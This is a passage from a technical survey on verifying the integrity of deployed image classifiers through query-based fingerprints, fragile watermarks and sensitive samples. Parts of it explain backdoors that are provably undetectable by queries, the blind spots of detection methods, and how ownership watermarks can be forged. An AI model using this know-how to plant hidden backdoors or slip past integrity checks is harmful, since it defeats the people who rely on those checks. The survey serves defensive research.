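A company worried about false alarms might require more than one mismatch. For one fixed altered model, Hoque and colleagues treat the number of mismatches as binomial, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. With ten pairs and $p = 0.3$, the chance of at least one mismatch is 97.2%, but the chance of at least two is 85.1%.

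### Correlated pairs and misleading averages

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten consecutive video frames of the same stop sign would break this assumption because their labels would tend to flip together or not at all, so the ten pairs would be little better than one at detecting a changed model.

In the two-dimensional example, dependence between flips can raise or lower the detection probability. Suppose the first weight is equally likely to become 0.98 or 1.02. The inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) each flip with probability 0.5, so the formula gives a 75% chance that at least one flips. But exactly one of them flips every time, so the detection probability is 100%. If the company instead stores (1.01, 1.00) and (1.005, 1.000), which are on the same side of the decision boundary, either both flip or neither does, so the detection probability is 50%.

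The formula can be quite accurate for inputs chosen separately. Gao, Tang and colleagues tested boundary inputs from an earlier method on a backdoored image classifier. A single input detected the change 62.46% of the time. From that rate, the formula gives 85.91% for two independent inputs, and the measured rate for randomly chosen pairs was 86.13%. On traffic signs, the formula gives 71.35% and the measured rate was 73.66%.

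Gao, Tang and colleagues build their inputs in pairs, with one input on each side of the same boundary, so the two are not independent. When they reduced the model's weights to 8 bits, these pairs did only slightly better than random pairs from the earlier methods. They suspect this is because the random pairs benefited from being independent.

A different error comes from averaging over many altered models. Researchers usually report how sensitive an input $x$ is by averaging over a collection $T$ of modifications. In the notation of Hoque and colleagues,

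$$s_T(x) = \Pr_{\theta' \sim T}\left[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) \neq \hat{y}_{\theta}(x)\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ is the label from the original weights and $\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x)$ is the label from modified weights drawn from $T$. The result depends on which modifications the researchers include and how much weight they give each one. An attacker doesn't draw a modification at random from their list.

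Putting such an average into the formula overstates the chance of detection. For one method of making sensitive samples, Hoque and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 12.99% across six types of modification. With $p = 0.1299$, 50 independent pairs should detect a change 99.9% of the time. But the rate was 30.61% for a backdoor and only 0.01% for fine-tuning the last layer, which 50 pairs would detect about 0.5% of the time. If every modified model had the average flip rate for its type of modification, 50 pairs would detect a change about 67% of the time, averaged over the six types.

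The gap arises because once a backdoor is almost certain to be detected, a higher flip rate for backdoors adds almost nothing and can't make up for the fine-tuning that goes unnoticed. The function $1 - (1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, so its average over several values of $p$ can't exceed its value at the average $p$. A company deciding how many pairs to send should therefore use the flip rate for the specific change it fears, or for the hardest change it wants to catch.

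### Labels, rankings and probabilities

These calculations all assume the service returns only the top-1 label. If it returns more, the company has more chances to notice a change.

Suppose a traffic-sign model gives the probabilities 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "yield" and 0.04 for "no entry", and a change to the weights swaps the last two probabilities. The top-1 label is still "stop", but a service that returns the top three labels in order now lists "no entry" second. The company can detect a change when any two neighbouring labels in the list swap places, not only the first two. A model with 43 classes can give 43 top-1 answers but 74,046 ordered lists of three.

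Probabilities carry even more information, because they determine the ranking and also show how far apart the classes are. The two-dimensional classifier's score $z$ can be converted into a probability with the standard formula $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The input (2, 1) has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.731. Doubling both weights raises the probability to 0.881 without changing the label of any input. Lowering the first weight to 0.98 instead reduces the probability to 0.723. Even a service that rounds to two decimal places would return 0.72 instead of 0.73, so the company could detect the change with an input far from the boundary.

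The company would still have to decide how small a difference in the probabilities to ignore, since running the same weights on different hardware can change the last digits. Le Merrer and Trédan also note that attackers have used probabilities to copy models, which gives many services a reason to withhold them. Their own test uses only labels, so it works with more services but makes changes harder to detect.

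### A change that no practical set of queries can find

Better inputs and more detailed answers make most changes easier to detect, but some can still escape detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test using queries will find it.

In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm hides a backdoor in the model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any customer's application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes without noticing the backdoor. A cloud provider that receives a clean traffic-sign model could add a backdoor in the same way, because the method works on a finished model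 and doesn't require the training data.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that anyone can compute quickly but nobody can feasibly reverse. Mathematicians haven't proved that they exist, but the security of digital signatures, among much else in cryptography, depends on them. Under this assumption, the theorem states that for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. Formally, let $h_n$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde{h}_n$ a backdoored one, and $A$ any efficient testing program that can query a model and outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. Then

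$$\left|\Pr[A^{h_n} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}_n} = 1]\right| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, no longer the number of pairs. The attacker can increase it to make the backdoor harder to find. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or 1 over any other fixed power of $n$, so for large $n$ the program gives practically the same verdicts on both models.

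Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can read the backdoored model's code. The company therefore can't find a revealing verification pair by choosing its inputs more cleverly, adapting each query to the previous answers, or first examining the altered model for weak spots.

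Sending more queries doesn't help either. If the flip probability were $2^{-128}$, for example, a trillion independent queries would have a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$ of finding a mismatch. Trying every possible input would work in principle, but there are $2^{24576}$ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. Having the service return a numerical score wouldn't help, because the proof also covers models that return one.

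The theorem doesn't apply to every change. Compressing a model to save money, or retraining it on poisoned images, usually shifts its boundaries in many places, and well-chosen pairs can reveal that. An attacker has to build the undetectable backdoor deliberately, but Goldwasser and colleagues think their method is simple enough to be a practical attack.

After an attack, the company might also obtain one of the manipulated photographs. It could then run the photograph through the reference model and the service, and a mismatch between the labels would show that the deployed model has changed. However, the proof also guarantees that seeing such examples doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

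Another response is to make the backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration to the input, the alteration has little effect on the average. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger alteration.

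Comparing the deployed model's digest with the original's would reveal this backdoor, provided that somebody could hash the file actually used to answer queries. If the same program runs two models and they disagree on even one input, their files must differ, and so do their digests.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that are white-box undetectable, meaning that an efficient program can't tell a backdoored model from an honest one even when it can read all the weights. They prove this only for certain networks with one hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to a wider class of networks, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa consider its method far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Their own backdoors work in a restricted type of deep network,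 and a tester who sees all the weights would do little better than guessing which models are backdoored, even with unlimited computing power.

Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise one of the white-box backdoors from 2022, because people without the key can find stronger manipulated inputs than the key provides. This weakens the case that the backdoor gives its owner any special power, but doesn't affect the theorem about queries.

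These white-box results apply to a tester who receives a model and has to judge whether its trainer was honest. A company that recorded the model file's digest before the attack has an easier task, because it only has to check whether the file has changed.

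## Experiments with watermark pairs taught to a model

An owner can plant a harmless backdoor in its own model and use it later to recognise copies. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to give arbitrary labels to a few odd images. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, it almost certainly descends from the marked model, because an independently trained model would be unlikely to give the same arbitrary labels. The scheme is meant to prove ownership, but its image-label pairs have the same form as other verification pairs, so a company might hope to use them to check integrity as well.

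### Teaching the pairs

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class. One image, for example, got the label "automobile". Because the labels are random, someone who learns a few pairs can't work out the rest.

During training, they added two trigger images to every batch of 100 ordinary images. The network then adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the same loss on both kinds of image. Leaving aside how often each image appears, the objective is

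$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; + \sum_{(t,\ell) \in T} -\log p_\theta(\ell \mid t),$$

where $D$ is the ordinary training set, $T$ the set of trigger pairs, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for input $x$. A collection of 50,000 images makes 500 batches, so the network sees each trigger image about ten times for every pass through the ordinary ones.

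The table gives the results for networks that learned the pairs from the start of training.

| Image collection | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Trigger labels matched, unmarked | Trigger labels matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

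The watermark lowered accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point. Teaching the pairs to an already trained network worked about as well at first, but those watermarks were easier to remove.

### Marking keys, commitments and the threshold

Adi and colleagues use the term "verification key" more narrowly than usual. Their secret marking key contains the trigger pairs, and their public verification key contains only a commitment to each image and each label. For image $t_i$ and label $\ell_i$, the owner draws random strings $r_i$ and $r'_i$ and publishes

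$$c_i = \mathrm{Com}(t_i, r_i), \qquad c'_i = \mathrm{Com}(\ell_i, r'_i).$$

Like a commitment to a model's weights, each commitment fixes its contents but hides them until the owner opens it. The random strings are needed because there may be only ten possible labels, and without the strings anyone could compute all ten commitments and see which one matches.

In a dispute, the owner gives the marking key to a judge, who checks three things:

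1. Every label is wrong for its image, since any good model would match correct labels.
2. The images and labels fit the published commitments.
3. The suspected model returns the committed label for all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the images.

With ten classes, an unrelated model should match about 10 of 100 random labels by chance. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the judge requires 90 matches, and the probability of reaching that by chance is below $10^{-77}$. The owner has to publish the commitments before the dispute, for example in a time-stamped public log. Otherwise, the owner could invent pairs after seeing the suspected model.

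If the pairs leak after the judge receives them, a thief could retrain the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues therefore sketch a publicly verifiable version of the check. The owner commits to extra pairs, and a hash of all the commitments determines which half, approximately, the owner must reveal. Anyone can check that the labels in those pairs are wrong. For the remaining pairs, the owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model returns the committed labels, without revealing the pairs. The team left a practically efficient version of this proof as an open problem.

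### A match after fine-tuning

Adi and colleagues considered hashing the weights to identify stolen models but rejected the idea. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model slightly, which preserves its accuracy but changes the digest, so the owner could no longer recognise it. A company checking whether its deployed model has been changed, however, wants the digest to change when the weights do.

In the paper's tests of its own watermark, the thief had as much training data and as many training passes as the owner. Networks trained on the pairs from the start matched roughly the same share of trigger labels after each of four kinds of fine-tuning. On ImageNet, further training raised classification accuracy from 66.51% to 66.62%, and the network still matched every trigger label. Retraining for a different task weakened the watermark more. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on another image collection,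 STL-10, matched 72% of its trigger labels, and an ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 matched 24%. The STL-10 test required restoring the original output layer, which someone with only black-box access can't do.

A smaller experiment shows what this means for integrity. Kallas and Furon (2022), in *ROSE*, taught a CIFAR-10 network random labels for 40 ordinary training images. The finished network returned 37 of the 40 labels. After 30 more passes of training at a low learning rate, it again returned 37. If $M$ is the number of labels that an unrelated model matches by chance, then

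$$\Pr[M \geq 37] = \sum_{m=37}^{40} \binom{40}{m} (0.1)^m (0.9)^{40-m} \approx 2^{-110}.$$

The fine-tuned copy therefore passes an ownership test easily. Even 16 matches would be enough for a judge who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of error.

A company checking integrity learns very little from the same result, because it gets 37 matches both before and after the change. If it applied the one-mismatch rule to the labels it had tried to teach, the three mismatches from the untouched model would also cause a false alarm. It can avoid that by recording the labels the finished model actually gives, but those may well survive the fine-tuning too. Each of three ways of storing the weights at lower precision also left the count at 37.

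A match with a robust watermark is thus strong evidence that the deployed model was derived from the original, but hardly any evidence that it is unchanged. A provider could fine-tune a watermarked traffic-sign model to misclassify stop signs, and the model might still pass the watermark check.

### Pairs that a small change should break

In *DeepAuth* (2022), Lao, Zhao and colleagues tried to make a fragile mark by teaching a model pairs so that each sample would lie just inside a decision boundary. They suspect that robust marks survive because training pushes the trigger images well away from the boundary.

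Suppose a program alters a photograph of a stop sign in small steps until the model calls it "yield". Call the first image with the new label $x_t$. The image before it, $x_{t-1}$, is still "stop", and the one after it, $x_{t+1}$, is "yield". Lao and colleagues retrain the model to label $x_t$ as "stop" while keeping the labels of its two neighbours. If $E$ contains all three images for every key sample, the objective is

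$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in E} L(f_\theta(x), y),$$

where $L$ is the usual classification loss. The boundary only has to move from just before $x_t$ to just after it, so another small movement can flip the label back.

Two further steps limit the damage to ordinary answers. The method uses images that took unusually large alterations to change class, and among these it prefers the ones that look least familiar to the network. If $H(x)$ is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes for $x$, the score for unfamiliarity is

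$$\sqrt{H(x)^{T} A^{-1} H(x)},$$

where the matrix $A$ summarises the same numbers for natural images. A high score means the image is unlike anything in the natural collection. Finally, the program adjusts each chosen image until the model's scores for the two competing classes differ by less than 0.0005.

Lao and colleagues used ten key samples per signature to make 1,024 differently marked versions of one model, so a signature can also identify which customer has which copy. They report an accuracy change of less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but many more answers changed than that. At the higher of two learning rates, 0.94% of ordinary test images went from right to wrong, 0.88% went from wrong to right, and 0.57% went from one wrong label to another. In total, the marked model answered differently on about one image in 40. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.92 or 1.57 points, depending on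 the learning rate.

The team then tampered with the marked models. Fine-tuning the last layer always changed at least one of the ten labels. On CIFAR-10, pruning between 50% and 95% of the weights nearly always changed more than 30% of the labels. They also ran 1,000 backdoor attacks, each of which worked on more than 95% of the images carrying the attacker's trigger. None of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models passed the check, even when it tolerated 40% wrong labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 2.0% of the backdoored models kept the whole signature, and 24.6% passed with the 40% tolerance.

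These are good detection rates, but most of the changes were large. The lightest pruning removed half the weights, and the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 used a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than the one used to embed the signature. The experiments don't show how small a change the signature can detect.

### A generator with a secret key

Retraining can lower a model's accuracy. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, cite a 2021 method whose retraining lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 91.2% to 90.3%. Their own method leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate generator network to produce the test images.

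The owner first writes down a secret list of 100 labels. The generator turns lists of 512 random numbers into images, and training adjusts it until the classifier gives those images the labels on the list. These aren't trigger pairs in the strict sense, since the owner fits the images to the model instead of teaching the model the images. The loss is

$$L = L_{cla}(Y_{fragile}, Y_{sk}) + a \cdot \mathrm{Var}(P).$$

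Here $Y_{sk}$ is the secret list, $Y_{fragile}$ is the classifier's current answers, and the first term measures how far apart they are. Reducing the variance of the classifier's probabilities, $P$, makes several classes almost equally likely, which places an image near several boundaries. The weight $a$ sets how much this second term counts.

The second term has a large effect on the classifier's probabilities. Without it, the classifier assigned one sample image to a single class with probability 0.998. With it, another image got 0.245 for its top class and between 0.146 and 0.149 for five others.

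Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored images for 60 passes. When only the last layer could change and $a$ was 1, all 100 labels stayed the same throughout, so the check missed the tampering. With $a = 100$, an 18-layer network kept 56% of the labels on average, and with $a = 800$ it kept 26%. A 152-layer network gave similar results.

CIFAR-100 was harder. Even after the team raised $a$ to 4,000, the classifier kept 68% of the labels on average and 97% at most. A user who sent all 100 images would have caught the change at every point. But when only three labels had flipped, a user who sent ten of the images at random would have had a 27% chance of noticing.

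The loss requires probabilities, which many services don't return, and training the generator in the usual way would also require gradients that depend on the classifier's weights. The paper nevertheless describes the method as needing only queries to the classifier. An owner has the weights, so these requirements matter mainly to outsiders who want to make a key.

In their survey, Gao and colleagues add that such generators are hard to train stably and that *DeepAuth* signatures may become confused when there are many users. Several later methods in the survey leave the model unchanged and search directly for sensitive samples.

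### False claims of ownership

The cheat that *DAWN* describes relies on finding inputs on which two models already disagree. A false claimant can also create pairs using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gives them a chosen wrong label. The claimant takes 40 images, picks a random label for each, alters each image until the model gives it that label, and presents the resulting pairs as an old watermark. Kallas and Furon estimate that each image takes about 100 steps and that each step is equivalent to two queries, so the whole forgery is equivalent to about 8,000 queries.

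Kallas and Furon criticise Adi and colleagues for claiming, without testing it, that their random images and labels make such attacks extremely hard. The criticism is fair, although publishing the commitments early stops a claimant from forging pairs after seeing the model.

*ROSE* makes forgery harder by not letting the owner choose the labels. In a first version, a keyed hash of each image determines its label. This barely helps, because a forger can flip the lowest bit of one pixel after another until the hash gives the label that the model outputs. Each flip changes the hash but probably not the model's output. With ten classes, this takes about ten tries per image.

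The final version hashes all the images together and derives every label from the result, so flipping one bit changes all the labels. If the required number of matches would occur by chance with probability $2^{-R}$, the forger needs about $2^R$ attempts, each of which hashes all $s$ images. At $R = 20$ and $s = 40$, this is about 42 million image hashes, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. A judge worried about forgery should therefore require far more than 20 bits. The 37 matches in the fine-tuning example give 110 bits, which makes forgery infeasible.

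Early publication doesn't stop every false claim either. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser can make false claims using transferable adversarial examples, which fool many independently trained models in the same way. The accuser prepares them on its own model before the victim's model exists. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that fingerprinting methods, which store a model's existing answers without teaching it new ones, are vulnerable to the same attack. The accuser registers a transferable fingerprint, then claims ownership of models that other developers register later.

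### Binding the pairs to a hash chain

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, let a hash function determine the images themselves. The owner picks a secret seed $K$ and applies a one-way function $F$ again and again:

$$B_L = F(K), \qquad B_{i-1} = F(B_i).$$

Each $B_i$ is the size of an input image and looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written in a base equal to the number of classes. With ten classes, a signature beginning 4, 0, 7 would give the first three images the labels 4, 0 and 7. The owner then trains the model on these pairs and the ordinary data.

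A forger can still alter a noise image until the model gives the right label, but the altered image no longer fits the chain. Adversarial methods follow gradients, which a hash function doesn't have, so the forger can only guess new seeds. The chain also lets the owner reveal the pairs in stages. Someone who receives $B_{20}$ can compute $B_{19}$ down to $B_1$ but not $B_{21}$, so the remaining pairs stay secret for a later dispute.

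Setting the threshold is tricky because a network may not spread random images evenly across its classes. When Choi and colleagues sent 10 million random images to a CIFAR-10 network, it put 99.62% of them in one class and never used five of the ten. Taking this imbalance into account, they calculate that 14 matches out of 100 are enough, with a chance of a false match of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

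That figure seems far too optimistic. It assumes that each class appears about equally often in the signature, so the favourite class accounts for about ten of the 100 labels. But about 12% of random signatures contain that class at least 14 times, and their holders could claim such a network with almost any seed. If signatures are random, keeping the chance of a false match below one in ten million means requiring at least 29 matches. The problem is worse if claimants can choose their signatures. The paper's example of a signature is a hash of the owner's name, so a claimant could try several spellings to get different signatures.

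The mark usually still meets the higher threshold after attempts to remove it. Choi and colleagues tried 16 removal methods, including fine-tuning, pruning and lower precision. Afterwards, the CIFAR-10 models still matched 67% of the labels on average, and the CIFAR-100 models matched 34%. Only transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a model trained for another task, removed the mark without ruining accuracy. In the same tests, the 2018 scheme also failed against transfer learning, against another removal attack on CIFAR-10, and against forged pairs. The chain lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on both image collections, about as much as other marks do.

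*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) also uses hashing to guard against forgery, but it embeds the watermark in the model's weights, so a verifier needs white-box access to read it.

*ChainMarks* combines a hash function with verification pairs, but it is still a way to prove ownership. The function hashes the owner's seed, not the model's weights, so the chain stays valid even if the model is changed. The labels don't provide an integrity check either, because a model can get 86 of 100 wrong and still pass the paper's threshold. To check integrity, the company would also have to publish a digest of the marked model's weights or commit in advance to a set of fragile pairs.

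## Experiments with inputs chosen to be sensitive

A company can get fragile pairs by searching for sensitive samples instead of teaching the pairs to its model, which stays unchanged. He et al. proposed this in 2018, and later teams have mostly kept the procedure but changed what the search looks for.

### Following the gradient

Let $W$ be the weights that the company wants to protect, and suppose an attacker changes them to $W + \Delta w$. The model has $r$ outputs, $f_1$ to $f_r$, one for each class. The most useful test input $x$ would make these outputs change as much as possible:

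$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{r} \left(f_i(W + \Delta w, x) - f_i(W, x)\right)^2.$$

The company can't solve this directly because it doesn't know $\Delta w$. He and colleagues therefore use a first-order expansion, which treats each output as a straight-line function of the weights:

$$f_i(W + \Delta w, x) \approx f_i(W, x) + \left(\frac{\partial f_i(W, x)}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w.$$

The gradient $\partial f_i / \partial W$ lists how fast output $i$ changes as each weight changes. According to the expansion, the squared change in output $i$ is about $\left((\partial f_i / \partial W)^T \Delta w\right)^2$. He and colleagues replace this with the squared length of the gradient, which no longer involves $\Delta w$, and add up the outputs to get the sensitivity

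$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \left\|\frac{\partial f_i(W, x)}{\partial W}\right\|_2^2 = \left\|\frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2.$$

The last expression is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table of gradients.

The paper describes the squared change as proportional to the squared length of the gradient, but this isn't true of every edit. If $\Delta w$ is at right angles to the gradient, the output doesn't change at all to first order, however long the gradient is. The replacement works on average for random edits. If each weight changes independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

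$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w\right)^2\right] = \sigma^2 \left\|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial W}\right\|_2^2.$$

An attacker who retrains a model to misread stop signs doesn't make a random edit, so the derivation can't guarantee good results against real attacks. Experiments are needed to test whether the chosen inputs detect them.

During the search, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 255, and the image must stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of an ordinary photograph $v_0$ so that the provider won't notice anything odd. The program starts from $v_0$, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases $S$ fastest, and resets any value that has left the permitted range. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, stopping early if the image is too far from the photograph.

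In the experiments, $W$ contained only the weights of the last layer. He and colleagues chose that layer because all the attacks they knew of changed it and because it affects the outputs most. An attacker who edits only earlier layers may still change the labels of these images, but the images were not chosen to be sensitive to those edits.

The objective also ignores whether the label is close to changing. Take the two-input classifier with the score $x_1 - x_2$, and convert the score into a probability $p$ with the standard formula. The sensitivity of that output is

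$$S(x) = p^2(1-p)^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

This gives 0.193 for the input (2, 1) and 0.126 for (1.01, 1.00), so the search ranks (2, 1) higher. But lowering the first weight by 2% flips only the label of (1.01, 1.00). The input (2, 1) would still be a good choice for a customer who sees exact probabilities, but one who sees only labels needs an input near the boundary.

### Neurons that don't respond

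Each sensitive sample also has blind spots. A weight $w$ leading out of a neuron multiplies the neuron's output $\alpha$ and adds the result to the input sum $u$ of a neuron in the next layer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} \cdot \alpha,$$

which is zero when $\alpha = 0$. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so many neurons are inactive for any given image.

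The ReLU unit from the discussion of hashing has incoming weights (0.5, −0.25), a bias of 0.25 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the input (0, 3), its sum is −0.5, so its output is zero. An attacker could raise the outgoing weight from 3 to 300 without changing the model's answer to this input. For the input (2, 1), the same change would raise the unit's contribution from 3 to 300.

He and colleagues describe neurons that stay off for the test inputs as a problem for detecting small changes, but changes of any size to those neurons' outgoing weights go undetected. Changes to the incoming weights are a little easier to detect, because a large enough change can switch the neuron on.

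The remedy is to choose several images that activate different neurons. The company generates a pool of sensitive samples and notes the set $P_i$ of neurons that image $i$ activates. It then looks for the $k$ images that together activate the most neurons:

$$\max_{|A| = k} \left|\bigcup_{i \in A} P_i\right|.$$

Nobody knows a fast way to find the best set in general, so He and colleagues use a greedy method. It starts with the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the image that activates the most neurons not yet covered. A standard result guarantees that this covers at least 63% as many neurons as the best possible set.

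In an example with a face-recognition network, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. None of the ten could reveal a change to the weights leading out of the other 800 neurons.

### Detection rates for sensitive samples

He and colleagues tested the method on VGG-Face, a 16-layer network that recognises faces. Their attacker had retrained selected neurons so that the network misclassified every image containing a trigger. When the service returned only the top-1 label, one sensitive sample detected the change in 94.1% of trials, two in 99.8% and three in 100%.

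Compression was harder to detect. The team reduced the weights of a CIFAR-10 image classifier from 32 bits to 8, which lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The table compares the measured detection rates with those predicted from the single-image rate using the formula for independent pairs.

| Images sent | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.3% |
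| 2 | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.91% |

The second image caught 69% of the cases that the first missed, compared with the 50% expected if the images were independent. The greedy selection probably explains much of the difference, since it picks a second image that activates neurons the first one didn't.

Results on a traffic-sign network also suggest that choosing images by coverage helps. After an attacker retrained the network to misread stop signs, two images chosen this way detected the change almost every time. Two sensitive samples chosen at random detected it 92.9% of the time, and two ordinary photographs only 10.6%.

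*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the conference version of the work, compares how many ordinary or selected images are needed to detect a change 99% of the time. Detecting 8-bit compression took 126 ordinary images or eight selected ones, although another table in the paper suggests that five selected images are enough. Detecting an attack that made the network read stop signs as "Speed 100km" took 77 ordinary images or two selected ones.

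The paper's headline claim of 103 times fewer queries comes from the same attack, with a tolerated miss rate of one in 100 million. At that rate, the company would need 309 ordinary images or three selected ones. The team measured such low rates by repeating the test 100 million times. These repetitions appear to use different images against the same altered model, so they provide little evidence about how the key would perform against another attacker's version of the same change.

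Detection was much easier when the service returned the top three labels in order. One image was then enough to detect the trojan, both kinds of poisoning and the compression in every trial. When the service returned the top probability, rounded to two decimal places, the detection rate for compression with two images was 69.9%, compared with 84.7% for labels alone, because most of the probabilities rounded to 100%. This test presumably compared only the probabilities, since a check that used both the label and the probability couldn't do worse than one that used the label alone on the same images.

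He and colleagues also tested random edits by adding noise to some of the weights in a single-layer face classifier. They detected more than 95% of the changes when the noise affected 1% of the weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as in the DeepiSign-G test, so this was a large change to a few weights.

The method cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so the company has to generate a new set of images from the new weights after each update. He and colleagues report that each image takes about 3.2 seconds to generate, which is a minor inconvenience for a model that changes once a month. Generating a new set for every user would take more computation.

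### Searching with a generative model

Because *PublicCheck* uses each verification pair only once, Wang and colleagues require pairs that take little computation to generate, look natural and vary unpredictably. The unpredictability is meant to keep old pairs from helping a provider train an altered model to pass new ones.

The independent server that stores the pairs also generates them. The developer encrypts the sample data before sending it to the server, and the broker receives a session key that lets it start the generation without seeing the data.

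The server generates images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $En$ compresses an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = En(x)$, called its latent code, and the decoder $De$ turns a latent code back into an image. The set of possible codes is called the latent space. Changing a number in a face's latent code can alter the lighting or the texture of the skin, so the result still looks like a photograph, whereas changing one pixel of the image usually adds a speck.

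For each starting image, the server looks for the smallest change $\Delta z$ to the code that makes the classifier $f$ give the decoded image a new label:

$$\mu = \arg\min_{\Delta z} \|\Delta z\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(De(z + \Delta z)) \neq f(De(z)).$$

A change of size $\mu$ puts the image at a decision boundary. The server then draws many random changes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and decodes each one. Some of the images fall just short of the boundary and keep the old label, while others fall just beyond it and get the new one. Wang and colleagues call them all encysted samples because they surround the boundary.

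The last step removes unnatural-looking images. The server uses a separate network, which measures how different two images appear to a person, to compare each candidate with about ten ordinary images of the same class. It keeps only candidates that are close enough to all of those images, which is about a quarter of them. The server then chooses one of the remaining candidates at random and stores it with the label that $f$ gives it.

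The search for $\mu$ doesn't use the classifier's weights. It tries random changes to the code and moves the average change toward those that bring the image closer to a new label. As written, its loss function compares the probabilities of the top two classes, so the search needs more than labels. Wang and colleagues mention a simpler greedy search, which could work with labels alone by increasing the change until the label flips.

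### How many queries PublicCheck needs

The experiments covered three kinds of backdoor, each of which worked on more than 95% of trigger images, and pruned models that had lost between 15% and 24% of their weights but less than two percentage points of accuracy. The choice of $\sigma$ matters a great deal because a smaller value keeps the images closer to the boundary. The table shows average detection rates and the GPU time needed to make one image.

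| Noise scale $\sigma$ | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | Queries for 100% | Seconds per CIFAR-10 image | Seconds per face image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 44.4 |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 5 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 7 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 repetitions, so a rate of 100% means that none of the 1,000 sets of images failed. This is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

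The jump in detection rate from one query to two is surprisingly large. At $\sigma = 0.05$, two independent images should detect 83.2% of changes, and averaging over several attacks should lower that figure. The measured rate was 94.9%, so the second image detected 88% of the changes that the first missed. The third detected only 37% of the rest. Wang and colleagues choose the images at random, without a coverage step, and don't explain this pattern.

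Randomly chosen ordinary images detected only 10% to 20% of the backdoors and 10% to 15% of the compressed models. Networks with more classes were easier to check. One query detected over 90% of the changes from pruning on CIFAR-100, compared with 57% on CIFAR-10, probably because a network with 100 classes has many more decision boundaries that pruning can shift.

Seven queries were enough for 100% detection even when the server started with images from only one class. Training the autoencoder on 5% of the data instead of 20% lowered the detection rate by less than two percentage points, but it made the images noticeably worse until the team added a step to improve them.

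The comparison with sensitive samples is less convincing. Wang and colleagues report that two queries detected compression on CIFAR-10 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for sensitive samples. The 84.4% figure may not come from a test on the same compressed model, because it matches the rate He and colleagues had published for 8-bit storage, whereas Wang and colleagues compressed their models by pruning.

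Their explanation has a similar problem. They suggest that pruning removes weights with little effect on the network's activity, and that such weights also have little influence on a gradient-based search. This is plausible for pruning, but storing weights at 8 bits rounds all of them, not only those with little effect.

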